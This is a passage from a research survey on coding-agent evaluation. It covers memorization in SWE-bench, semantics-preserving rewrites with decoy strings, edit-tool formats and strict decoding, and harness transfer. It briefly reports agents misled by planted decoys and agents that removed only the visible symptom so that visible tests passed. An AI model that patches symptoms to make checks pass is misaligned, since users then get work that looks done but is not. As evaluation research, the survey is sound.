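To measure how much remembering a task helps a model, and not just whether it remembers, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified and had agents fix the same bugs. They reworded the bug reports and renamed each repository's own files, classes and functions. They also reordered definitions within files and rewrote code to do the same thing in a different way, but to save time they did this only in the code that the reference fix touches.

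A translator between the agent and the repository does the renaming. The agent might see Django's class `QuerySet` as `LedgerSuite`. The translator restores the real names before any command runs, so the program itself never changes.

| Model | Original | Renamed only | Full disguise | Retained share, full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 81% |
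| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 75% |

All four models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model little more than a shell. They are older or cheaper models, so the loss may be larger or smaller for the strongest ones. Gemini's loss is not directly comparable with the others because Gemini was run only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of memorization.

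Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the bug report made almost no difference, and reordering or rewriting the code lowered scores by between 0.8 and 3.4 points. The agents mainly had trouble navigating the code. In the two models with a detailed breakdown, more than 80 percent of the extra actions went into searching, reading and trying things out. In the original version of one Django task, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the directory where Django keeps its database models and found the right file at once. In the altered version, it submitted the same fix but needed 217 actions instead of 37.

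The new names may have hurt performance because they no longer matched the model's memory, or because they were bad names. Even someone who had never heard of Django might find `LedgerSuite` a confusing name for a set of database results. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on 110 bug-fix tasks created after the model's release. The tasks came from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a pipeline that continually collects tasks from public repositories. The model resolved 17.27 percent of the 110 tasks both with and without the disguise.

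That result is weaker than it looks, because 17.27 percent represents only 19 solved tasks. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as it did on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15. Chance can easily produce or hide a difference of four or five tasks.

The effort figures are more convincing. The disguise made GPT-5.4 mini take 76 percent more actions on SWE-bench Verified but only 8 percent more on the new tasks. If the only problem were bad names, they should have slowed the agent about equally on both. For this one model, most of the loss therefore probably comes from removing familiarity. The losses of 6 to 14 points roughly indicate how much SWE-bench Verified overstates the performance a user could expect from agents like these on private code, even if the bugs there are no harder.

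Chen and colleagues also found the effect when they had two of the models answer 144 questions about three repositories instead of fixing bugs. On a 100-point scale, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4 mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only half a point, but it took 43 percent more actions. It explored more than GPT-5.4 mini in both experiments, which may be why its score fell less.

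### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Agents can also be sensitive to much smaller changes than renaming every class. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, from August 2026, uses a catalog of 14 rewrites that leave a program's behavior unchanged. Some resemble routine tidying, such as swapping the branches of a conditional or renaming a local variable. Others add clutter, such as code that never runs or an error handler that only passes the error on. Two add decoys by copying a term from the bug report into an unused string or the name of a method that does nothing.

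Here is how three of these rewrites might change a function in the date parser from the earlier example. The original is:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    if len(text) > 10:
        return parse_timestamp(text)
    else:
        return parse_day(text)
```

The rewritten version is:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    note = "empty date"
    if not (10 < len(text)):
        return parse_day(text)
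    else:
        return parse_timestamp(text)
```

The modified version swaps the branches, reverses the comparison, and adds an unused string that repeats a phrase from the bug report. Both versions give the same result for every input, so the crash on an empty date still needs fixing. But an agent that searches for "empty date" now also finds the unused string, which is unrelated to the crash.

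Such rewrites can change a program's behavior in ways that are easy to miss. Reversing `a + b` is harmless for numbers but changes the result for text. Some programs inspect their own variables, so even adding an unused one can change what they do. The researchers applied each rewrite everywhere it would fit in three large projects and ran about 43,000 tests, and no test result changed. They also ran each task's own tests on its rewritten repository. This is good evidence that behavior stayed the same, though tests never cover everything.

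Each rewritten repository combined three of the 14 rewrites, chosen at random. These rewrites always affected the files that the agent would have to edit, and often other files too. The experiment covered 54 tasks and tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and the much smaller open model Qwen 3.6-27B. Each model worked in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. OpenCode offers 13 tools and can delegate parts of the work to subagents. The four models, two harnesses and two benchmarks gave 16 configurations, with 17,280 runs in total.

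The resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and 6 of those drops were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant drop across 16 configurations. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Most were much smaller, as these averages over the four models show.

| Benchmark | Harness | Original resolve rate | Average drop |
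|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.7 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the least of the four models, and 5.2 in OpenCode, the most. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest drop of all in mini-SWE-agent but the smallest of the four in OpenCode. The researchers conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, harness and codebase.

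Some of this reshuffling is probably noise, since each configuration covers so few tasks. Three tasks account for about two thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop. Other single tasks moved sharply the other way. For example, MiniMax in OpenCode scored 55 points higher with the rewritten code on a task from the plotting library seaborn. A larger sample might show a more stable order, but for now a good result in one harness is weak evidence of a good result in another. The order of the models by plain resolve rate hardly changed, so an ordinary leaderboard would not have shown the problem.

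Even successful runs became more expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, their cost rose in all eight configurations, by up to 23.0 percent. Much of the increase came from reading and writing more text at each step, since the number of steps rose by at most 9.9 percent. Opus in mini-SWE-agent took about a fifth fewer steps, but its steps were so much longer that its cost still rose. On SWE-bench Pro, the increases were smaller and occurred mainly in OpenCode.

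The researchers also read 20 transcripts closely. In one, Opus searched for a keyword from the bug report and was misled by decoy strings that contained it. In another, Kimi wrongly blamed a failing test on a string that one of the rewrites had split in two, and submitted a faulty fix. Some agents cleaned up the odd-looking code as they worked, which made their changes larger and riskier.

MiniMax once found in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and it restored the earlier version. Agents did this so often in early trials that the researchers limited how many files could contain decoys. A company's awkward code usually has no cleaner version to restore, so the experiment may understate how much such code affects an agent that has to work with it.

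### Why finding vulnerabilities suffers more

The losses are much larger in security work. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on C and C++ projects that each contained a known vulnerability. Without a bug report, the agent had to find the flaw and write an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

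Across nine combinations of model and harness, agents succeeded in an average of 32.8 percent of attempts on the original code and 19.1 percent after Zhu and colleagues rewrote it without removing the vulnerability. The rewrites imitated changes developers had made in real projects, such as moving repeated code into a shared function or replacing a chain of conditions with a lookup table. The researchers found these patterns in about 2,000 commits and used the 21 most common. They checked the rewritten code with each project's own tests, with inputs collected over 48 hours of automated testing, and by replaying the original crash.

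They also tried six artificial rewrites similar to those in the August study, including new variable names and code that never runs. Average success then fell only to 26.9 percent. This makes it possible to see roughly where the larger loss comes from:

| Work | Rewrites | Average retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing reported bugs | Artificial and refactoring-like, mostly local | 95–99% |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Artificial | 82% |
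| Finding vulnerabilities | Modeled on developers' changes | 58% |

The task and the rewrites both seem to matter, but the split between their effects is only approximate because the bug-fixing experiment used different models, a different programming language, and rewrites that were not identical to the six artificial ones here.

Unfamiliar code is probably less of a problem for bug fixing, because the bug report describes the symptom and often names a function. Without a report, the agent has to follow data from the program's input through many functions to the point where something goes wrong. If it misses one step, it may never reach that point. In the networking library Mongoose, the agent found a vulnerability in one version but missed it in the next, which behaved identically. A developer had moved the code that copies and sends data into a separate function, and the agent followed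 false leads until its budget ran out.

This would also explain why the developers' changes do more harm than the artificial ones. Moving code between functions breaks up the path the agent has to follow, whereas swapping the branches of a conditional leaves all the code in view. Moving code is also harder to reverse. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol which rewrite they had used and let it tidy the code first, it regained 25.9 points after artificial rewrites but only 3.5 after the developers' changes.

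Even with four times the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol did 19.8 points worse on the rewritten code than on the original. Zhu and colleagues examined failed runs on six tasks and found that only a fifth of these runs had used up the budget. In the rest, the agent had stopped with an input that triggered no vulnerability. Combining three rewrites lowered the same model's success rate from 63.3 to 20.0 percent.

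The task selection probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved quickly in the original code. Since success can flip between neighboring versions of a project, this favors versions that happened to suit the agent, and almost any change would make such a version harder on average. The results fit this explanation. Moving code into shared functions lowered success, but so did putting the code of shared functions back wherever the program used it, so neither style can be the harder one to read in general. The models may also have remembered the original versions, which come from public projects.

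The August study has a similar bias, since it used tasks that Opus 4.5 had already solved. The bias probably matters less there, because the agents in that study solved most tasks in either form.

### Knowledge from outside the repository

In all of these experiments, the repository contained everything the agent needed, but in practice developers often have to look elsewhere. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng et al., 2026) contains 500 tasks of four kinds, drawn from 246 repositories. In the first kind, the agent fixes a bug using information from another project. In the second, the fix requires specialized knowledge of a field such as quantum physics or bioinformatics. In the third, the agent updates a whole repository after one of its dependencies has changed. In the fourth, it starts with an empty folder and builds a repository from a written specification.

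GPT-5.4 was tested in Codex twice, once with the standard instructions and once with instructions that encouraged it to search the web. The table shows the share of tasks it resolved, except in the last row, which shows the average share of tests passed.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Average lines changed in the reference solution | Standard instructions | Encouraged to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
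| Fixes that need another project | 200 | 191 | 46.2% | 55.2% |
| Fixes that need specialized knowledge | 72 | 158 | 41.7% | 61.1% |
| Updates to a changed library | 178 | 282 | 44.4% | 48.6% |
| New repositories from a specification | 50 | 3,528 | 61.6% | 61.7% |

Encouraging the model to search helped most where it was most likely to lack information. On specialized fixes, GPT-5.4 solved 44 of 72 tasks with this encouragement and 30 without it. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, even in such a small sample. The encouragement made no difference when the task was to build a repository, where the specification already describes what the program should do.

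Chen, Meng and colleagues compared eight models with and without search tools in OpenHands, an open-source harness. They blocked certain addresses and commands so that the agents couldn't look up the original fix. Search raised the average score of seven models, but never by more than 2.6 points. In 32 comparisons, each between one model's scores with and without search on one kind of task, the score was higher with search in 20 and lower in 10. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with search had the best average in OpenHands, at 48.7 percent.

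The effect of missing knowledge is probably larger than these gains suggest, because agents often misused what they found. In one task, the agent needed another program's source code but found only general documentation, which it misread. In another, it followed advice for a version of Django too new for the repository. More searching did not reliably improve results. An agent has to recognize which information applies to the code it is working on, which a developer who knows the project would do almost without thinking.

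Task size probably explains much of what remains. The average reference fix in SWE-bench Verified changes 11.6 lines, and even the smallest kind of task in *BeyondSWE* is more than 13 times as large. The difference is clearest in the empty-folder tasks, where GPT-5.4's 50 repositories passed almost 62 percent of their tests on average, but only 2 passed all of them. The model could evidently write most of each program but had trouble getting thousands of lines right together.

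### Scientific software

Specialized knowledge can matter even when a fix looks small. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) contains 119 tasks from 98 scientific repositories in fields ranging from chemistry to astronomy. In one task, a program has two ways of describing the same crystal, and the agent must make them agree without changing the crystal's physical energy. Someone who doesn't know which quantities have to stay constant could easily remove the visible error and leave the science wrong.

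The agents could run one set of tests while they worked, but success depended on a hidden set with different scales, orderings or boundary conditions. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best result. It averaged 96.6 percent on the visible tests but passed all the hidden tests on only 47.9 percent of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with 42.0 percent, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 40.3 percent.

Xu and colleagues read the failed attempts of eight agents and gave each failure one of four explanations. The last column shows the sum of their counts.

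| Main reason for failure | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete scientific idea | 24 | 18 | 177 |
| Correct for the case shown, but not extended to others | 11 | 19 | 153 |
| Correct in one place, but incomplete across the system | 21 | 21 | 211 |
| Removed only the visible symptom | 2 | 13 | 98 |

The first two reasons concern the science and account for 52 percent of the 639 failures. The others could occur in any large codebase. This suggests that unfamiliar science causes about half of the failures, but the categories overlap. A fix that works only for one kind of crystal could count as a failure to generalize or as an incomplete repair. This overlap may explain why two related models have such different counts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 48 incomplete repairs and 6 failures to generalize, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 19 and 23.

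If the agents mainly lacked scientific knowledge, giving it to them should have helped. For 91 tasks, Xu and colleagues could remove the extra scientific guidance, such as equations and expert advice, without changing the code, the tests or the definitions that the task required. They ran two models with and without it:

| Model | Solved without guidance | Solved with guidance | Only without | Only with |
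|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 29 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15 | 21 | 3 | 9 |

The guidance helped the weaker model and seemed to hurt the stronger one, but neither result is firm. If guidance had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about one time in seven. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes settled on the supplied explanation too early and didn't check it against the running program. The experiment measures only the value of extra advice, because the agents always had the basic scientific context and whatever science they had learned in training.

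All eight agents did better on the benchmark's tasks that required investigating an unexplained scientific discrepancy than on its ordinary bug reports, which is hard to reconcile with science being the main obstacle. Opus 5, for example, solved 65 percent of the investigations but only 38 percent of the bug reports. The investigations may be easier in other ways, so a lack of scientific knowledge could still be hurting the agents. But the result suggests that specialized subject matter alone is a poor predictor of which tasks agents will fail.

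### Private company code

Even obscure public repositories may be in the training data. In *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs instead uses production code it licensed from private companies. In one task, an agent must repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax, while certain customers are always exempt. The agent must also handle addresses that the tax service rejects and report each sale once the customer has paid.

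Eight models, each in a harness that suits it, attempted ten such tasks eight times each. Specific Labs published these results in September 2026:

| Model | Harness | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
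| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.2% |

The figures are less precise than 640 runs would suggest, because the runs cover only ten tasks. If Fable's 80 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. If all its runs on the same task had the same result, the 80 runs would amount to only ten observations, and the margin would be about 30 points. The true uncertainty is between the two, so the order of the models could easily change with ten different tasks.

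Specific Labs has a commercial interest in the result, because it licenses private code and low scores support its argument that benchmarks need such code. It describes its instructions as slightly underspecified, and says that the agent must be able to discover any requirement they omit. Real requests are often like this, but an agent can then fail because it did not find a company rule, misread the request, or could not coordinate changes across several services.

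The experiments with disguised repositories give some idea of how much the privacy of the code contributes. Agents lost 6 to 14 points when Chen, Yang and colleagues removed familiar names but kept the same bugs. The gap between Real-SWE and SWE-bench Verified is much larger. Agents resolved 16 to 39 percent of tasks in Real-SWE, while the six agents in the rare-language study resolved 73 to 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, even though several of the Real-SWE models are newer and stronger. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from larger, vaguer tasks and from business rules that the agent has to discover. Real-SWE cannot confirm this because it has no equally large and terse tasks in well-known public code for comparison.

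## Tool formats that differ from those used in training

Each harness accepts edits only in its own format, so an agent can fail to change a file even if it is proficient in the language and understands the codebase. A model trained on one format may handle another badly, even when its instructions define the new format exactly.

### How text becomes a tool call

The server that runs the model joins the instructions, the tool schemas and the conversation into one prompt, with special markers between the parts. The model learns in training to write one of these markers when it calls a tool, followed by the tool's name and arguments. If the arguments don't fit the schema, the harness usually returns an error message, and the model tries again.

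As the programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *Better Models* (2026), a model without further constraints follows the schema only because it has learned the convention.

Constrained decoding does force it. A model writes one token at a time, and at each position it gives every token t in its vocabulary a probability p(t). Normally, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities. With constrained decoding, it first sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again:

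p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

Suppose a tool accepts two fields, and the model has just finished writing the second. The model assigns 80 percent probability to a closing bracket and 20 percent to a comma, which would start a third field. Without constraints on its output, one call in five would include a field that the tool doesn't have. Constraining the output to the tool's format rules out the comma and raises the bracket's probability to 100 percent.

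Anthropic calls this strict mode. Its documentation, *Strict tool use*, gives the example of a booking system that needs the number 2 but might otherwise receive the text "2" or "two". Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes a schema setting that forbids undeclared fields. Strict mode guarantees only the form of a call, so an edit that fits the schema can still put the wrong code in the file.

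### One edit in three formats

Suppose the agent wants the date parser from the earlier example to return nothing when the text is empty. It could write the change as a standard patch:

```diff
--- a/dates.py
+++ b/dates.py
@@ -41,3 +41,5 @@
 def parse_date(text):
+    if not text:
+        return None
     if len(text) > 10:
         return parse_timestamp(text)
```

The plus signs mark added lines. The numbers between the @ signs mean that the passage starts at line 41 and grows from three lines to five. Codex uses OpenAI's variant of this format, which uses the surrounding code instead of line numbers to specify where the edit goes.

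Claude Code's edit tool takes a flat pair of strings, the old text and the new:

```json
{
  "file_path": "dates.py",
  "old_string": "def parse_date(text):\n",
  "new_string": "def parse_date(text):\n    if not text:\n        return None\n"
}
```

Pi, an open-source harness, takes a list, so that one call can make several replacements:

```json
{
  "path": "dates.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "def parse_date(text):\n",
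      "newText": "def parse_date(text):\n    if not text:\n        return None\n"
    }
  ]
}
```

Each format has its own difficulties. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that models were far less accurate with line-numbered patches than when they wrote out the full code. The models had trouble getting the line numbers right even when every line of the code they were given was numbered.

Search-and-replace edits don't need line numbers, but the old text may occur more than once in the file. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), a program converted known correct edits into several formats, so model errors could not affect the results. Standard patches always produced the right file but used 17 to 64 percent more tokens. Search-and-replace produced the right file for only 81 to 94 percent of edits, because the tool changed the first match when there were several. Claude Code rejects an edit if the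 old text has several matches. Pi's tool also requires the old text to be unique, according to the source code in *How to Build a Harness*.

A Claude model may have to write the flat pair and the nested list quite differently, even though they look alike in the examples above. Anthropic doesn't publish the format its models use for tool calls, but Ronacher infers from leaked fragments that they write a simple argument such as `old_string` as plain text between tags, and a list such as `edits` as JSON, the notation used above. If so, a model using Pi's tool must write every line break in the new code as `\n` and keep track of which brackets it still has to close.

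### Invented fields in newer Claude models

In July 2026, Ronacher reported that two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes included an unsupported field when they called Pi's edit tool, and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models did not do this. In the rejected calls he inspected, the old and new text were correct byte for byte, and the only error was the extra field at the end.

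The name of the extra field kept changing. Some names, such as `requireUnique` and `matchCase`, were plausible options for a search-and-replace tool, but others, such as `children` and `cost`, had no obvious use.

The fault depended heavily on the earlier conversation. Ronacher could not produce it by asking for an edit in a new session, and needed transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis, in which the model had already done some work. When he continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20 percent of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate, and turning on strict mode ended the failures.

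The strict-mode result is the least surprising, since constrained decoding makes an undeclared field impossible. The other two figures are rough because they come from one user's session, and Ronacher doesn't say how many calls he made. Reliably distinguishing a 20 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one takes about 200 calls in each condition. The 20 percent figure also doesn't show how often Pi's users met the fault, because not every transcript produced it.

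A rejected call normally wastes time and tokens but doesn't make the whole task fail. These failures depended on the history, so they were probably not independent. If they had been independent, and each attempt had a 20 percent chance of failing, three failures in a row would have happened less than 1 percent of the time.

### Why a better model might do worse

Ronacher suspects that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something very similar. Earlier Claude models also trained on tools, but at that time Anthropic had no harness of its own that was the obvious one to target.

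Claude Code tolerates many mistakes in tool calls. Ronacher looked through its compressed source code and found that it repairs broken characters, accepts alternative field names (such as `path` for `file_path`), silently drops fields it doesn't recognize, and doesn't use strict mode.

Suppose a model undergoes reinforcement learning in a harness that drops stray fields from tool calls. If the model makes the same edit in two attempts but includes a stray field in one of them, both attempts fix the bug and receive the same reward, so training doesn't make the stray field less likely.

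This would explain why training doesn't remove stray fields, but not why the model writes them. Ronacher attributes that to interference from a strong habit. In Claude Code, an edit has an old string, a new string and sometimes a third field, `replace_all`. After writing Pi's `oldText` and `newText`, the model may therefore tend to add a third field, but it has never learned a name for that field in this format. It makes up a plausible name each time, which would explain why Ronacher saw dozens of different names instead of one repeated mistake.

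An unfamiliar format was not enough to cause the failures, so something about the newer models must have contributed. Pi made the nested list its edit tool's only format in version 0.63.2, to reduce invalid calls caused by mixing two formats. Pi's *Changelog* (2026) dates the next version to 29 March 2026. Models released before then can have had little or no practice with the nested list alone, yet Ronacher did not see the fault in these older models. He recalls that one of them, Opus 4.5, adapted exceptionally well to other edit tools when it came out.

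Anthropic has not made its training set-up public, so it is unknown whether the models were trained in a forgiving harness. Ronacher observed Claude Code's tolerance in the product, but Anthropic could have trained the models in a stricter version or with many different tools.

### Other explanations and a test

Nested JSON is also hard to write. The stray fields appear just after the model closes the `newText` string, which may hold several hundred tokens of code. The model must then either close the bracket or add a comma, and Ronacher thinks this is where it is least certain what comes next. This difficulty could well explain where the errors occur, but it can't by itself explain why only newer models make them, unless those models also write longer edits.

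The conversation history clearly matters too, but nobody has shown how. Earlier reasoning might strengthen the model's trained habits, or might just make the conversation longer and more distracting. Ronacher doesn't say whether he ran the older models on Baudis's transcripts. If he tried them only in easier sessions, the difference between generations may be smaller than it looks, since even Opus 4.8 made no such errors in a new session.

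Ronacher tested every available Codex model except GPT-5.6, and none showed the fault. This is weak evidence for his hypothesis, because OpenAI's models differ from Anthropic's in much more than the harness used in training.

An experiment on an open model could separate these explanations. Researchers would train two copies of the same starting model by reinforcement learning on the same bug fixes, both with a flat edit tool like Claude Code's. For one copy, the harness would silently repair malformed calls, and for the other it would reject them. The researchers would then give both copies and the starting model Pi's nested tool, in the same saved sessions and without constrained decoding, and count the stray fields. The explanations predict different results:

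| Model tested | Tolerance and habit together | Habit alone | Difficulty of nested JSON alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Few | Few | Many |
| Trained, bad calls repaired | Many | Many | Many |
| Trained, bad calls rejected | Few | Many | Many |

Varying the length of the edits and removing the earlier reasoning would show how much each contributes to the fault. Even a clear result would show only that this kind of training can cause the fault, not that it caused it in Claude.

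### Whether later models still do it

Pi's users would not normally see whether Claude Opus 5.5 writes stray fields when unconstrained, because Pi turned on strict sampling by default before it supported the model. According to Pi's *Changelog*, version 0.84.2 introduced strict sampling as an experiment, and version 0.86.0 made it the default for the edit tool and other built-in tools. Pi added support for Opus 5.5 in version 0.87.1 and has since made it the default Claude model.

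No one seems to have published a retest of Opus 5.5 or other later Claude models with strict mode off. Pi lets an extension turn strict mode off for a tool, so anyone with transcripts like Baudis's could run one.

Strict mode has its own drawbacks. Anthropic limits the complexity of tool definitions in this mode, and Ronacher guesses that this is why Claude Code doesn't use it. He also thinks constrained decoding can make a model's output worse in general, though this case made him more willing to accept the technique.

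### Edit formats compared across models

Another remedy is to choose a format that suits the model. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Can Bölük, February 2026) compared three edit formats across 16 models. Bölük took files from React, a JavaScript library, and put a small bug in each, such as by flipping a true-or-false value or renaming an identifier. Each model got a plain-English description of the bug and tools for reading, editing and writing files. Each model attempted 180 of these tasks three times in each format.

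Two of the formats were Codex's patches and the replacement of old text with new. Bölük invented the third, hashline. When the model reads a file, each line comes with a short label calculated from its content, such as `2:f1` for line 2. To edit the line, the model gives the label and the new text, so it doesn't have to copy the old text. If the file has changed since the model read it, the label usually won't match, and the tool rejects the edit.

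Patches were the worst format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7 percent of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2 percent. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7 percent of the tasks with patches and 68.3 percent with hashline, so its score with patches greatly understated its ability to fix these bugs.

Hashline matched or beat text replacement for most models, even though Bölük had just invented it, so no model could have been trained on it. A new format can evidently work well if it is easy to write. The patch failures may therefore come partly from patches being hard to write, and not only from the models' lack of training on them.

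The comparison is less fair to Codex's format than to the others. Willison (2026) notes in *4th July 2026* that OpenAI has said it trains its models to use this format effectively. Bölük also believes that OpenAI's servers use constrained sampling to steer Codex models toward valid patches. He offers no direct evidence, but Ronacher points out that OpenAI lets developers attach a grammar to a custom tool, so the technique is available. If Bölük is right, other models using the format lack both the training and the constrained sampling, so his failure rates are a poor guide to how well patches work in Codex.

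The smaller differences are also uncertain. Gemini 3 Flash solved 78.3 percent of the tasks with hashline, which Bölük reports is 5.0 points better than Google's own approach. With 540 runs in each format, a gap of that size is about the largest that chance would usually produce. Bölük also graded each repair by comparing the file with the original, so a correct fix written differently could count as a failure. Neither problem could explain the rise from 6.7 to 68.3 percent.

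Older results that Bölük cites also show that the effect of a format depends on the model. In tests with the coding tool Aider, changing the format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26 to 59 percent, but GPT-3.5 scored only 19 percent with the better format because it could not reliably write valid edits. Willison asks whether harnesses such as Pi should include several edit tools and use the one that works best with the user's chosen model.

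### The same abilities in different tools

An agent with a shell doesn't depend on its edit tool to the same extent, because it can also change a file with a command or a script. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested how much the design of the tools matters in that case. Their August 2026 study gave agents six sets of tools that could do much the same things:

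- a shell alone
- a shell with simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files
- a shell with a search tool that takes questions in plain English
- a shell with a tool for recording hypotheses
- a shell with a scratchpad for notes
- Python code in place of tool calls

Three models each attempted 65 bug fixes from SWE-bench Live ten times with each of the six sets, for 11,700 runs in total. For any one model, the resolve rate was similar across the sets, but consistency and cost differed. The table shows the estimated chance that nine attempts at the same task would all succeed, averaged over the tasks.

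| Model | Shell alone | Shell and simple tools | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 25.2% |

The simple tools helped Qwen3Coder-30B, a small open model, far more than they helped Kimi and Sonnet. Qwen3Coder-30B made fewer malformed commands and broken edits with them, which is probably why its results became steadier. Its chance of nine successes rose 4.7-fold, but from a very low starting point. Kimi and Sonnet gained about one or two tasks out of 65, which could easily be noise, although all three models improved.

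Stronger models used more tokens with the simple tools, because they made several calls to do what they would otherwise have done in one shell command. Writing Python took 41.6 percent fewer steps and 56.3 percent fewer tokens than using the shell alone, with about the same resolve rate. The hypothesis tool and the scratchpad made little difference, since the models mostly used them to write down reasoning they would have done anyway.

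These small effects are compatible with Bölük's large ones. His agents had no shell, so when an edit failed they could only try again or rewrite the whole file. Xu, Saghir and colleagues also chose designs that existing agents use, which may well have been in the three models' training data. Their study therefore shows that models cope well with several common tool arrangements, but it did not test a format as unfamiliar as Pi's nested list may have been to Opus 4.8.

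## Moving a trained agent to a different harness

Besides a different edit tool, a new harness brings different standing instructions, tools for searching and running code, methods of shortening long conversations and rules for when to stop. Developers of open models tend to record training trajectories in a single harness, usually OpenHands, but users choose a harness for its cost, license, speed or handling of private data, and often use a different one.

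In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested how much changing the harness matters for four open models of 30 to 32 billion parameters. For the test, they built software, also called DCAS, that translates messages between a harness and a model. It lets even Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, run an open model without changes to the harness.

Thangarajah and colleagues compared four trained models with the two Qwen models they started from, using SWE-bench Verified and allowing at most 100 turns per task. SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on OpenHands trajectories. SERA and Nex-N1 came from other training pipelines, and Nex-N1's used trajectories in many formats. Among the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, OpenHands mixes planning with action, and mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a shell.

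| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B (starting model) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

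The four fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores were published previously, while their scores in the other harnesses come from new runs. Developers have good reason to publish results from a favorable setup, so the drop in scores outside OpenHands may look somewhat larger than it is.

### Three kinds of failure

Most of the losses are partial: the agent still works in the new harness but resolves fewer tasks. Nebius, for example, does best in OpenHands, worse in Claude Code, worse still in OpenCode, and worst in mini-SWE-agent, where it scores 29 points lower than in OpenHands.

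SWE-Lego scored 8.4 percent in OpenCode for a different reason. It writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser cannot read, so most of its runs contained no usable action. This is a more severe form of the problem with malformed edit calls described earlier. The score is therefore almost no evidence of how well SWE-Lego could fix bugs in OpenCode if something translated its calls.

Context limits caused another kind of complete failure. SERA and Nex-N1 had been fine-tuned on contexts of up to 32,768 tokens, but Claude Code has a fixed output limit of 32,000 tokens. If the server reserves that many tokens for the reply, only 768 remain for the input. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the instructions and tool definitions of a later Claude Code version at 16,600 tokens. Requests to both models failed until Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models'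 context by rescaling how they encode each token's position. The table gives the scores after this change.

An engineer can fix a parser or a context limit without retraining the model, so only the gradual losses in performance help show whether training makes a model's skill specific to one harness.

### Did fine-tuning cause the gap?

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning made the models more sensitive to the choice of harness, because the starting models' scores vary less from harness to harness. The starting models do vary less when measured in points. The gap between best and worst scores is 21.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 13.6 for Qwen3-30B, compared with 27.8 to 44.2 for the fine-tuned models.

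But the starting models score so low that they have few points to lose. The share of its OpenHands score that each model retains gives a less tidy picture:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
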